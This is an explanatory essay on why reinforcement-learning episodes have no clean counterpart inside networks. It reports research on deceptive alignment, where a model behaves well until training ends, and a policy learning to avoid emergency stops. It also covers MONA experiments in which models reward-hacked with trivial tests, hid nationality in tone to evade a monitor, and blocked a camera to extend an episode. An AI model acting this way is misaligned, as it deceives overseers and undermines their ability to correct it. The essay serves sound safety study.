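# Why training episodes have no clean counterpart inside neural networks

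## What a training episode is, and why researchers look for it inside models

In machine learning, a training episode is a stretch of interaction that a training setup treats as one unit, such as a game, a conversation, or one attempt at a task. It usually begins with a reset and ends with a score. The people who design the training decide where an episode starts and stops. For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether anything inside the trained network corresponds to these boundaries, but it matters a lot for some AI safety proposals that would have researchers look inside a model for goals that extend past the end of the episode. Such a search assumes that something in the network corresponds to the end of the episode.

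### Some basic machinery

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. One run of the calculation from input to output is a forward pass, and its intermediate results are the network's activations. The weights stay the same from one run to the next, while the activations are discarded unless the network is designed to carry some of them over.

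Training changes a network's weights. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's outputs were. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and a program called the optimizer changes each weight slightly in that direction. This step is called a gradient update. In reinforcement learning, the loss depends on reward, a number that scores what the network did, such as +1 for winning a game. The training software receives the reward, but the network does not need to receive it as an input.

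A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. Its context window is all the text it can draw on when it produces the next token, including its own answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, likens this to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text used in training. To find out what a network's activations contain, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whose turn it is in a game. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

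### What happens when a chess game ends

Take a program that learns chess game by game. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), from a course on reinforcement learning, sets the case up in three lines: the state is the board position, an action is a legal move, and the reward comes at the end of the game, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. What the program learns from is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow a given move:

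G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Here R₁ is the reward right after the move and Rₙ is the reward after the last move of the game. In chess every term but the last is zero, so every move in a won game has a return of 1, including blunders. Under the simplest learning rule, the program waits for the game to finish, then moves its estimate V of each position it passed through slightly toward the return G. The new estimate is V + α(G − V), where α sets the size of the step. If α is 0.1, a win raises an estimate of 0.2 to 0.28.

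Five things happen together when this game ends. The pieces go back to their starting squares. The sum G stops, so the next game's result doesn't affect what the program learns about this game's moves. If the network carries a memory from move to move, the software resets it to zero. The software also closes the record of the game and opens a new one, so the training data is divided by game. Now that the result is known, the optimizer may update the weights.

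| When the game ends | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| The board returns to the starting position | Simulator |
| Later rewards stop counting for earlier moves | Loss |
| The network's carried memory goes back to zero | Activations |
| One sequence of training data stops and another starts | Input |
| The weights may change | Optimizer |

The simulator, the loss and the optimizer all lie outside the forward pass. They affect the network only by giving it a fresh board as input and, at some point, slightly changing its weights.

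In chess, the five look like a single event because a game has an obvious end. The McGill lecture's next example is dialogue, where the state is everything said so far, the action is the next word or sentence, and the reward is the user's satisfaction. The same scheme fits, but the user may come back tomorrow with a follow-up question, and somebody has to decide whether that belongs to the same episode.

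### Modern training pulls the five apart

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, doesn't match the textbook picture. It learned by playing against itself, and each finished game was scored −1, 0 or +1 under the rules. But its designers kept a single network that was "updated continually", according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how finished games went into a queue, where newer games pushed out older ones. Gradient descent ran alongside on positions from the queue, so no update was tied to the end of any particular game.

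Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can learn from a game before it ends. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains that the standard version runs several copies of a game for a fixed number of steps and then learns from those steps, whether or not the games have finished. With two copies and segments of 100 steps, it learns from steps 1 to 100 of both, then from steps 101 to 200, and so on. An Atari game can last 100,000 steps, so PPO would go through 1,000 rounds of learning during one game of that length. The method works even if the game never ends. If a copy finishes in the middle of a segment, it restarts immediately, so the segment contains the end of one game and the start of another.

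The software then has to mark where one episode ends and the next begins. In PPO with an LSTM (a type of network that carries a memory from step to step), it passes along an end-of-episode flag and zeroes the memory when the flag is set. PyTorch's *Recurrent state lifecycle*, the documentation for a reinforcement learning library, describes what happens if the flag is present but wrongly stays unset: the network gets no signal that a new episode has started, so its memory carries over from the previous one. The bug is hard to find because the rewards still look plausible.

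In a working chess setup, the software around the network resets its memory between games, so the network doesn't have to recognize the boundary. If the flag that triggers the reset is faulty, the network still receives a board with all the pieces on their starting squares. It could learn to discard its old memory on that cue, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The point where rewards stop counting can also shift, so Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the span of time that training actively pressures a model to optimize over from the unit people would intuitively call an episode.

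### A robot run five times

Safety researchers' interest in this goes back to a thought experiment by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a trained network that itself searches among possible plans for ones that score well on some objective, and call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" from the Greek for below, as the opposite of "meta"). Its objective is whatever training happened to produce, and may differ from the base objective, which the training process uses to select among networks.

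In their example, the network controls a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The robot's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, on as many runs as it can. The first two of the five runs are training, and the last three are deployment, when the weights no longer change. If the robot makes a wrong move in training, an update replaces its objective with the base objective, and from then on it heads for A. They also assume that the robot knows all this.

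If the robot goes to B on the first run, the update follows and the sequence is B, A, A, A, A, with one visit to B. If it waits one run, the sequence is A, B, A, A, A, again with one visit. If it goes to A twice and heads for B only after training is over, the sequence is A, A, B, B, B, with three visits. The best plan by the robot's own objective is therefore to behave exactly as its trainers want until they can no longer correct it.

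The result depends on which runs the robot's objective covers. If the robot has the same knowledge and the same preference for corner B, but its objective covers only the current run, it goes straight to B on the first run, because B is worth one and A is worth nothing. Training then corrects it, as intended.

Hubinger and colleagues call the waiting strategy deceptive alignment, and they give three conditions for it:

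1. The network has an objective that "extends across parameter updates" (parameters are the weights). Without one, it has no reason to influence what an update does to it, and it pursues its own objective right away.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give anything up now, since it expects later gains not to depend on what it does in the current episode.
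3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, whether because training ends or because of something it does itself. If the threat is permanent, playing along for a while gains it nothing.

The third condition concerns expectations, so a network that wrongly believed training was over could meet it too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out that a robot that doesn't know which run it is on could still gamble by going to B at random some of the time. If it goes to B with the same probability p on every run, it can expect p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² visits. This peaks at about 1.13 when p is 5/9, slightly more than the one visit it gets by going to B every time. So an inspector who found no trace of "training ends here" in a network could not conclude that the network was safe. The gamble still requires an objective that adds up visits over several runs.

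The first condition concerns updates and doesn't mention episodes. In the robot example the two line up, since each training run ends with a possible update, but in PPO they often don't. An objective confined to a single 100,000-step game would extend across hundreds of updates. Conversely, if a setup collects many short games before each update, an objective could span several games without crossing an update. A researcher testing for the first condition and a researcher testing for a beyond-episode goal could therefore look at the same model and correctly reach opposite answers.

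The network also does not have to represent itself as surviving an update. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can equally describe a series of agents, each linked to the next by an update, in which the current agent acts to affect what its successors do. They think it is unclear how an objective that extends this far would arise. They consider the most plausible case to be a training setup that rewards such an objective, for instance one in which actions have permanent consequences across episodes.

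### Catching the change early

Evan Hubinger later proposed a way to prevent deceptive alignment in which the key property is myopia, meaning that the model does not act for the sake of outcomes beyond some near limit. The proposal partly relies on relaxed adversarial training, in which an adversary describes situations where a model might behave unacceptably, without having to construct an actual input. An overseer then estimates how likely such behavior is and penalizes the model for it. This helps with triggers that nobody can produce during training, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor yet. However, Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* acknowledges that the method has little chance of working unless the overseer can see well enough inside the model.

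Hubinger thinks the overseer should inspect the model throughout training for signs that it is becoming non-myopic, meaning that its objective is starting to reach beyond the near term, rather than look for deception. A model that is already deceptive, and capable enough to understand the tools researchers use on it, has a reason to defeat them. Penalizing the deception that the tools do find may just train the model to hide it better. By the first of the three conditions, a model can't be deceptively aligned unless its objective reaches beyond the near term, so it must become non-myopic before it can become deceptive. An overseer who catches the start of that change can steer training away from it while the model still has no reason to deceive anyone.

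This argument requires a model to become non-myopic well before it becomes deceptive. Non-myopia is necessary for deception, but that alone doesn't guarantee a gap between them. If a few updates could take a model from myopic to skillfully deceptive, the overseer might never inspect it in between. Hubinger's scheme therefore needs a buffer of models that fail the check but aren't yet dangerous, wide enough that training can't jump across it. As a result, the check would rule out many models that plan far ahead but would be harmless and useful. One can also dispute the pessimism about late detection, since an overseer that trains alongside the model might get better at spotting deception as the model gets better at deceiving. Hubinger has since put less emphasis on defining myopia and more on improving general tools for interpreting networks.

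Even if the argument is right, the overseer still needs to know what to measure. "Non-myopic" means caring about outcomes past some limit. If that limit is the end of the episode, the overseer has to find it, or something that represents it, in the network's weights and activations. A network might well represent outcomes 500 steps ahead and choose its actions accordingly. But whether step 500 falls inside the episode depends on whether the episode is defined by the simulator's reset, the sum in the loss or the optimizer's schedule, and these definitions can give different answers. The network may not represent any of them. The overseer would then have to get the episode's length from outside the network and convert it into whatever units the network uses for the future, such as moves, tokens, finished tasks or calendar dates, assuming it uses one unit consistently.

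## How the end of an episode enters reinforcement learning

After every step, the simulator returns a new observation, a reward, and a single bit called the end-of-episode flag. The training software uses this flag to decide when to reset a network's memory. The flag also appears at a specific point in the learning rule, so we can trace how much of its information reaches the network.

### What the flag does

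The chess program described earlier waits for a game to finish before it learns anything. Many methods learn from every step instead, by bootstrapping, which means using the network's own estimate of future reward in place of rewards that haven't come in yet. Suppose an agent in state s takes an action, gets reward r and arrives in state s′. The software then moves the estimate V(s) toward the target

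y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The flag d is 1 if the episode ended on this step and 0 if it didn't. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9 and V(s′) is 5. In the middle of an episode, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but on the last step it is just 1. If V(s) was 4 and the step size α is 0.1, the update raises the estimate to 4.15 mid-episode and lowers it to 3.7 at the end.

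The flag doesn't have to pass through the network. To calculate the target, the software runs the network on s′ and gets 5 whether or not the episode is over. It multiplies that 5 by 1 if the episode continues and by 0 if it has ended. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to narrow the gap between V(s) and the target. Through the learning rule, the flag affects the network only by changing this adjustment, which slightly changes the network's output the next time it receives s.

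The same formula appears wherever researchers train this way. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) uses it for simulated walking robots. *ReBound* (2026) gives a version for driving in which the flag marks a collision. The target excludes all reward after the collision, even though the car may well keep moving, so the learned value covers only what happens up to the first collision.

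A network can still learn about the end of an episode if its observations indicate when the end is near. If every race stops at a finish line, the network's weights can come to reflect the typical values of states near the line. But if the observation is the same with one step left as with a hundred, a network without memory has to give both states the same value.

### Termination and truncation

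A walking robot's episode may end because the robot falls over or because the software stops the simulation after 1,000 steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning, calls the fall a termination because it depends on the state the robot has reached. The time limit is a truncation because the robot could have carried on. No reward can follow a termination, so the value after it is 0. After a truncation, the software should use an estimate of the final state's value. In the formula above, d is therefore 1 for a fall and 0 for a time limit.

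Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the last lap ends in a termination, the best driver may cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because nothing after the line counts. If it ends in a truncation, training favors driving as though the race continued, which is slower over the laps that count but safer at the end.

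Training data can also break off in the middle of a game, because PPO collects it in fixed-length segments. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast code for these calculations, fills in a continuation value at the break, even though the episode has not ended. It also guards against an easy mistake after a truncation, which is to bootstrap from the next state stored in the data. That state belongs to the next episode, so using its value would credit the agent with the value of a fresh start.

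How the software labels the end of an episode can change behavior even when the rewards stay the same. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can halt a policy (a network that chooses actions) with an emergency stop. During fine-tuning, the added reward was always zero and each stop was marked as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate at the task collapsed. A termination removes any reward the policy could have collected later, so it acts as a penalty that nobody wrote into the reward. The remedy was to mark the stops as truncations.

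### One time limit, several lessons

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of training an agent under a time limit. The time-aware agent receives the remaining time as an extra input, and the software treats the limit as a termination. The standard agent doesn't receive the remaining time, but the software still treats the limit as a termination. Another agent doesn't receive the remaining time either, but the software bootstraps at the limit, as it should for a truncation. This method is called partial-episode bootstrapping.

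The smallest example that distinguishes them involves no choices. The task gives a reward of 1 on every step, the observation never changes, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the software cuts off each episode after 10 steps.

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, with a reward of 1 at each step and a discount factor of 0.9. With k steps left, the discounted reward still to come is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ). An agent with a clock can learn this exactly, so its value estimate falls from 6.51 on the first step to 1 on the last. An agent without a clock must use the same estimate for all ten steps. If it trains on full observed returns, the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average, 4.14.

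One-step bootstrapping without a clock gives another value, about 5.26. The target is 1 + 0.9V on nine steps out of ten and 1 on the last, so the average target is 1 + 0.81V. V settles where it equals that average, at 1/(1 − 0.81). If the software also bootstraps at the cut, the target is 1 + 0.9V on every step and V settles at 10.

| Training method | Learned value |
|---|---|
| Remaining time as an input | 6.51 with ten steps left, 4.10 with five, 1 with one |
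| No clock, full observed returns | 4.14 throughout |
| No clock, one-step bootstrapping, cut treated as termination | 5.26 throughout |
| No clock, bootstrapping at the cut | 10 throughout |

The episodes are ten steps long in every row, but only the agent with the clock learns anything that counts down to the end. The value of 4.14 depends on the episode's length, and would be 6.05 with twenty-step episodes. But a task that never ended, with a discount of about 0.76, would also produce 4.14, so nobody could recover the time limit from that number alone. The value of 10 would be the same under any time limit or none.

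Neural networks show the same pattern. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO to balance a simulated pendulum in episodes of 1,000 steps. PPO learned a value that declined accurately toward the time limit when the remaining time was an input, but learned a constant value when it wasn't.

### When the difference changes what an agent does

In Pardo and colleagues' gridworld, an episode lasts at most three steps. An agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right cell and 20 for reaching the bottom-left cell. It loses 1 for each move and nothing for staying put. The time-aware agent goes to the nearest goal if it has enough time and otherwise stays where it is. The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the top-right cell, however far away it is.

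The standard agent goes wrong because its targets conflict. Away from the goals, a third of its updates come on the last step, where the target for a move is −1. In the other two thirds, the target also includes the value of the next cell. The learned value is 49 next to the 50-point goal, and the formula from Pardo and colleagues then gives 31.3 two moves away, 19.7 three moves away and 12.0 four moves away. But an episode lasts only three steps, so the agent can't reach the goal from four moves away. If the other goal is also out of reach, the best the agent can do from that cell is to stay there and collect 0.

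Training on complete returns prevents this leak because it never uses the value of a neighboring cell, but the agent still needs to know the time. Pardo and colleagues give a two-state task in which waiting gives a reward of 0 and jumping gives 1, but the jump leads into a trap that gives -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't track time can't learn this, so the best it can do is never jump.

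Their simulated one-legged hopper learned very different behavior depending on how training handled the time limit. With a 300-step limit and a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because the fall that would follow was never simulated. With bootstrapping at the limit, a hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours.

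The time-aware hopper's network contains something that corresponds to the end of the episode, because its designers supplied the remaining time as an input. A network might also infer the time without that input. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the time limit never varies, elapsed time is enough, and an agent can measure that from the start of the episode. Some observations, such as the distance covered so far, also change steadily with time, and a network with a memory can use earlier observations. So a network without a clock input may still track time.

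Language models face the same problem with real clocks. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated with a time limit of 240 to 360 seconds. Some were told only the total time at the start, while others were told the seconds remaining at every turn and did better.

### Putting the boundary in the discount

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) showed that a task with episodes can be rewritten as one that never stops, by letting the discount γ depend on the state, action and next state. Setting γ to 0 on the transition that ends an episode then has the same effect as the end-of-episode flag.

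White's example is a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent can go left or right, and every step has a reward of −1. Going right from s₃ takes the agent back to s₁. The discount is 1 everywhere except on that transition, where it is 0, so the target for going right from s₃ is −1 + 0 × V(s₁) = −1. For an agent that always goes right, the values of the three states are −3, −2 and −1, just as they would be if each trip along the chain were a separate episode. If the discount on that transition were also 1, the negative rewards would add up forever. A recording of the agent's movements would show the same sequence with either discount, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.

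The discount of 0 has to be assigned to the transition, not to a state. If every arrival in s₁ had a discount of 0, going left from s₂ would also exclude all later rewards. That move would then have a value of −1, but it should be −4 for an agent that goes right from then on.

White also tested this on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Turning adds a penalty, which is larger with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0 on the pickup, the taxi minimized its turns on the way to the passenger and ignored which way it would be facing afterwards, for a total reward of −8. A discount of 0.1 made the boundary partial, so later rewards still counted a little, and the total improved to −7.7. When White instead applied the discount of 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi kept returning there and never delivered anyone.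 The road network and the passenger were the same in all three runs.

In White's scheme, the world's dynamics determine which state follows which. The task specification is added to these dynamics and includes the discount, which sets the point where later rewards stop counting. Two programs could learn from the same stream of experience with the discount set to zero at different points, and neither would be wrong about the world. In a related observation, Towers and colleagues note that Gymnasium's function for testing whether a state is terminal matches no element of the classical mathematical description of an environment.

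Pardo and colleagues treat the limit in a naturally time-limited task as a fact about the environment, which is why they want the agent to have a clock. This is compatible with White's account. White's chain keeps the return to s₁ in the dynamics, where a network with a memory could observe it and learn to predict it, but the zero appears only in the learning target. A network could therefore represent the reset perfectly and still contain nothing that corresponds to the point where rewards stop counting.

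### Language models and the shared advantage

When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they usually treat each token as an action and often give only one reward, when the response is complete. In PPO, a separate value network, or critic, estimates the expected reward from each unfinished response. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) sets the value after the last token to 0, as an end-of-episode flag would, and notes that the discount is usually 1.

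Each token's update is scaled by its advantage, which is how much better things turned out than expected. In the simplest version, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before the token. If a response gets a reward of 1, a token written when the critic's estimate was 0.5 has an advantage of 0.5, and a later token written when the estimate had risen to 0.9 has an advantage of 0.1.

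Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, does without the critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the software scores each one against the group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If the model makes a mistake at token 40 and corrects it at token 400, both tokens get +1 as long as the final answer is right.

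This method has no V, no bootstrapped target and no d. The episode enters the calculation only as the set of tokens that share one advantage. That advantage also depends on the other responses in the group, which were never in the model's context when it wrote this one. If only the first of the four responses had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73, with no change to its text. If all four had been right, its advantage would have been 0 and, as *DAPO* (2025) notes, the model would have learned nothing from the group.

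The stretch that shares one outcome or advantage can be very long. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on tasks of more than 30 turns in which every turn shares the final outcome. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), the GRPO comparison runs allow up to 100 turns, and every token the model produced, including its reasoning and tool calls, gets the same advantage. Some systems share one advantage across several context windows.

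Length limits raise the question of termination and truncation again, and developers disagree on the answer. *DAPO*'s default was to penalize any response that hit the limit, which can punish sound reasoning for being long. Leaving those responses out of the loss raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found instead that giving cut-off responses negative advantages made the model use fewer tokens without holding back its later improvement. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), leaving out cut-off responses ruined a training run because so many good responses were hitting the limit that little data remained, and raising the limit fixed the problem.

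*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) pauses generation after a window of 8,000 tokens and updates the model by bootstrapping, which means using a value estimate for the unfinished text. The response then continues in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens, so a single response can span several weight updates.

These choices can affect what the model learns. *DAPO* later added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. A language model has its answer so far in its context, so it can learn to finish as the answer gets long. It then learns a habit about length, which could also come from a preference for short answers without any hard limit.

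When training uses a critic, this is the network that learns to predict how much reward is still to come before the end, but the model that users talk to normally doesn't include it. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and often don't save the critic at all. Qi and colleagues discard the critic after training, so they can give it the reference answer, which the policy never receives.

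Some systems keep the critic after training. Liu and colleagues used it to guide a search over possible continuations, which raised the model's success rate at writing text with a requested sentiment by about 30 percentage points. In AlphaZero, one network produces both the move probabilities and the values. But an ordinary chatbot is deployed without its critic, so a researcher who found a clean signal for the end of an episode in the critic would not have found it in the deployed system.

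## Which later consequences a learning algorithm rewards

The end-of-episode flag keeps later rewards out of a single update's target, but training can still reinforce behavior that leads to reward after the flag. An action can change the situation in which the next episode starts, and some learning algorithms reward a network for that even though nobody intended them to.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers call an episode. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for not optimizing. A model could ignore everything after that span, and gradient descent would not push it to stop.

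The unit that designers call an episode often matches the incentivized episode, because designers tend to pick units that end with a reward and a reset, but this needs checking in each case. In Carlsmith's illustration, an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode, but if training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

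If training eventually stops, its end date limits how long after an action a consequence can occur and still affect an update. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can respond to anything an action causes more than six months later. For an action on June 30, the limit is one day.

### Ten minutes of gold coins

Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible in those ten minutes will do well. A model whose goal is to collect as many as possible over all time may do just as well, since picking up the nearest coins also serves that goal. If both collect 12 coins, they get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. The incentivized episode is ten minutes long for both models.

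Training could still produce the all-time goal. Carlsmith suggests this goal might be simpler, and gradient descent might favor simple goals as well as rewarded ones. The goal might also survive despite getting slightly less reward, if training isn't strict enough to remove it. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions in a trillion years, yet has produced some people who care about what happens then.

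The length of the incentivized episode doesn't limit how far into the future a model's goals can extend. That length is also hard to measure. Carlsmith says he has no precise definition of the incentivized episode, and he worries that readers will mistake a reassuring fact about the intuitive episode for a fact about the incentivized one. He recommends looking closely at the training process and running experiments.

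### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments to find out when a learning algorithm leads a system to improve its score by changing its own future inputs. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behavior would raise performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though it weren't there. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the rewards stay the same.

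One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. The agent cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward depends on what it did in this round and the last one:

| Last round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current round's reward and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The discount factor is 0, so only the current round's reward should count, and an agent passes the test by defecting. With a discount factor above 1/2, cooperating would be better.

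The simplest learner in the test uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The agent observes nothing, and its whole policy is a single number that sets how often it defects. Let p be the probability that it cooperates now, and q the probability that it cooperated in the last round. Its expected reward in this round is

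q − p/2 − 1/2

The update treats q as fixed, so raising p by 0.1 appears to reduce the reward by 0.05, and the agent learns to defect. But if the agent keeps the same policy for many rounds, q equals p and the average reward is p/2 − 1/2, so raising p by 0.1 increases the average reward by 0.05. The learning rule lowers p anyway because it gives the current choice no credit for its effect on the next round.

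Carlsmith is unsure whether this argument covers an agent that can't tell a good day from a bad one. If a day turns out better than the agent expected, training might strengthen whatever policy led to it. In this test, that effect cancels out on average because the agent makes a fresh random choice in each round, so it gets the bonus for having cooperated last time whichever action it picks now. Krueger and colleagues found that plain gradient learning almost never led to cooperation.

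### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning estimates how good each action is and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. With a discount of 0, the estimate in this test is the average reward that has followed the action so far. If the agent had cooperated in half of the previous rounds, whether it went on to cooperate or defect, the average would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would usually defect.

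But the agent usually repeated its last action, because it picked the action with the higher estimate except for a 10% chance of choosing at random. Cooperation therefore mostly followed cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection mostly followed defection, with a reward of −1/2. These averages made cooperation look better, although defecting would have earned a higher reward in every round.

The agent doesn't settle on pure cooperation either. If it switches to defecting after a long run of cooperation, the first defection earns 1/2, but each later one earns −1/2. The average for defecting soon falls below the average for cooperating, and the agent switches back. In the runs that went this way, Krueger and colleagues found that both averages hovered around −0.07. This implies that the agent cooperated in about 86% of rounds, which fits the 80–90% they observed.

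This result depended on a carefully chosen start. Each agent began with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and its starting state was fixed as though it had just cooperated. With that start, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Without it, every agent learned to defect. This is weak evidence about how often the problem would arise in practice, but it proves that a discount of 0 can't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

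### Selection around the updates

Population-based training trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, the software replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth, including their weights. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward on the last of those T steps, and each learner's own updates still used a discount of 0.

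Each learner's gradient updates push it toward defecting, but the selection step spreads cooperation. Selection compares learners that have different histories, and a steady cooperator scores 0 while a steady defector scores −1/2. The learners often ended up cooperating when populations were large and the intervals between selection steps were short. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the software more chances to copy it.

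Some cooperation appeared even when T was 1, so a longer time span can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues propose a second mechanism, in which selection responds to the link between a learner's current policy and what it did in the previous round. To separate the two, they replaced the selection step with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. Q-learning, which has no outer layer, shows that the link with past behavior can produce cooperation without a longer time span.

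The same contrast appeared in a supervised learning test with no actions in the usual sense. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying on the next step and can be predicted perfectly. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss, so it lowers the total if that variance is greater than 0.25. Plain gradient descent kept predictions near 0, while population-based training with many learners often pushed the prediction up, which increased the current loss but reduced later loss.

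Their third experiment simulates a news recommender that learns to predict which article a user will click. Showing a user an article increases interest in its topic among users of the same type, and users who like what they see come back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the user base sooner. The extra shift appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

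Carlsmith notes that such outer layers may push much more weakly than gradient descent. Trying several learning algorithms and keeping the one that works best is also a kind of outer layer, though he thinks it is too weak to matter much. Under population-based training, it's hard to give a single length for the incentivized episode, because the gradient updates respond to one round, the selection step responds to more, and the result depends on which is stronger.

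### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the resulting reward goes to the next learner placed in that copy. Cooperation no longer spreads, because it helps a rival in the selection step.

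In both the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction test, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to near the level seen with plain gradient learning. It also stopped Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in the recommender simulation. It slowed learning under ordinary training and didn't noticeably reduce the shift in users under population-based training. The copies of the simulated audience diverge, so the best predictions for one may be wrong for the next, and Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method isn't suitable there. Context swapping works best when the copies stay interchangeable, which is hard to arrange when the environment consists of people.

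### Cutting credit while the task continues

In those experiments, training rewarded consequences past the point where the designers meant to stop. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does the reverse with language models. The model works through a task of several steps, but each step's update uses only that step's reward. An overseer can add approval for actions that look useful for the rest of the task, as long as the approval doesn't depend on the actual outcome.

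The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward by a route its designers wouldn't want and needs at least two steps to do it. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

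With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also affected the update for writing the tests. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Both methods used the same scores, and the models tried the cheating strategy under both, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the second step's reward reinforce the first step. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they think this affected what it explored and learned.

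In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while positive cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

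The third experiment uses a small gridworld where the agent can affect when the episode ends. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. Each box pushed in gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of -0.01. An agent that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera with a box, which kept the episode going until it had pushed both boxes in. An agent that optimized over one step, with approval based on the intended strategy, pushed in only one box.

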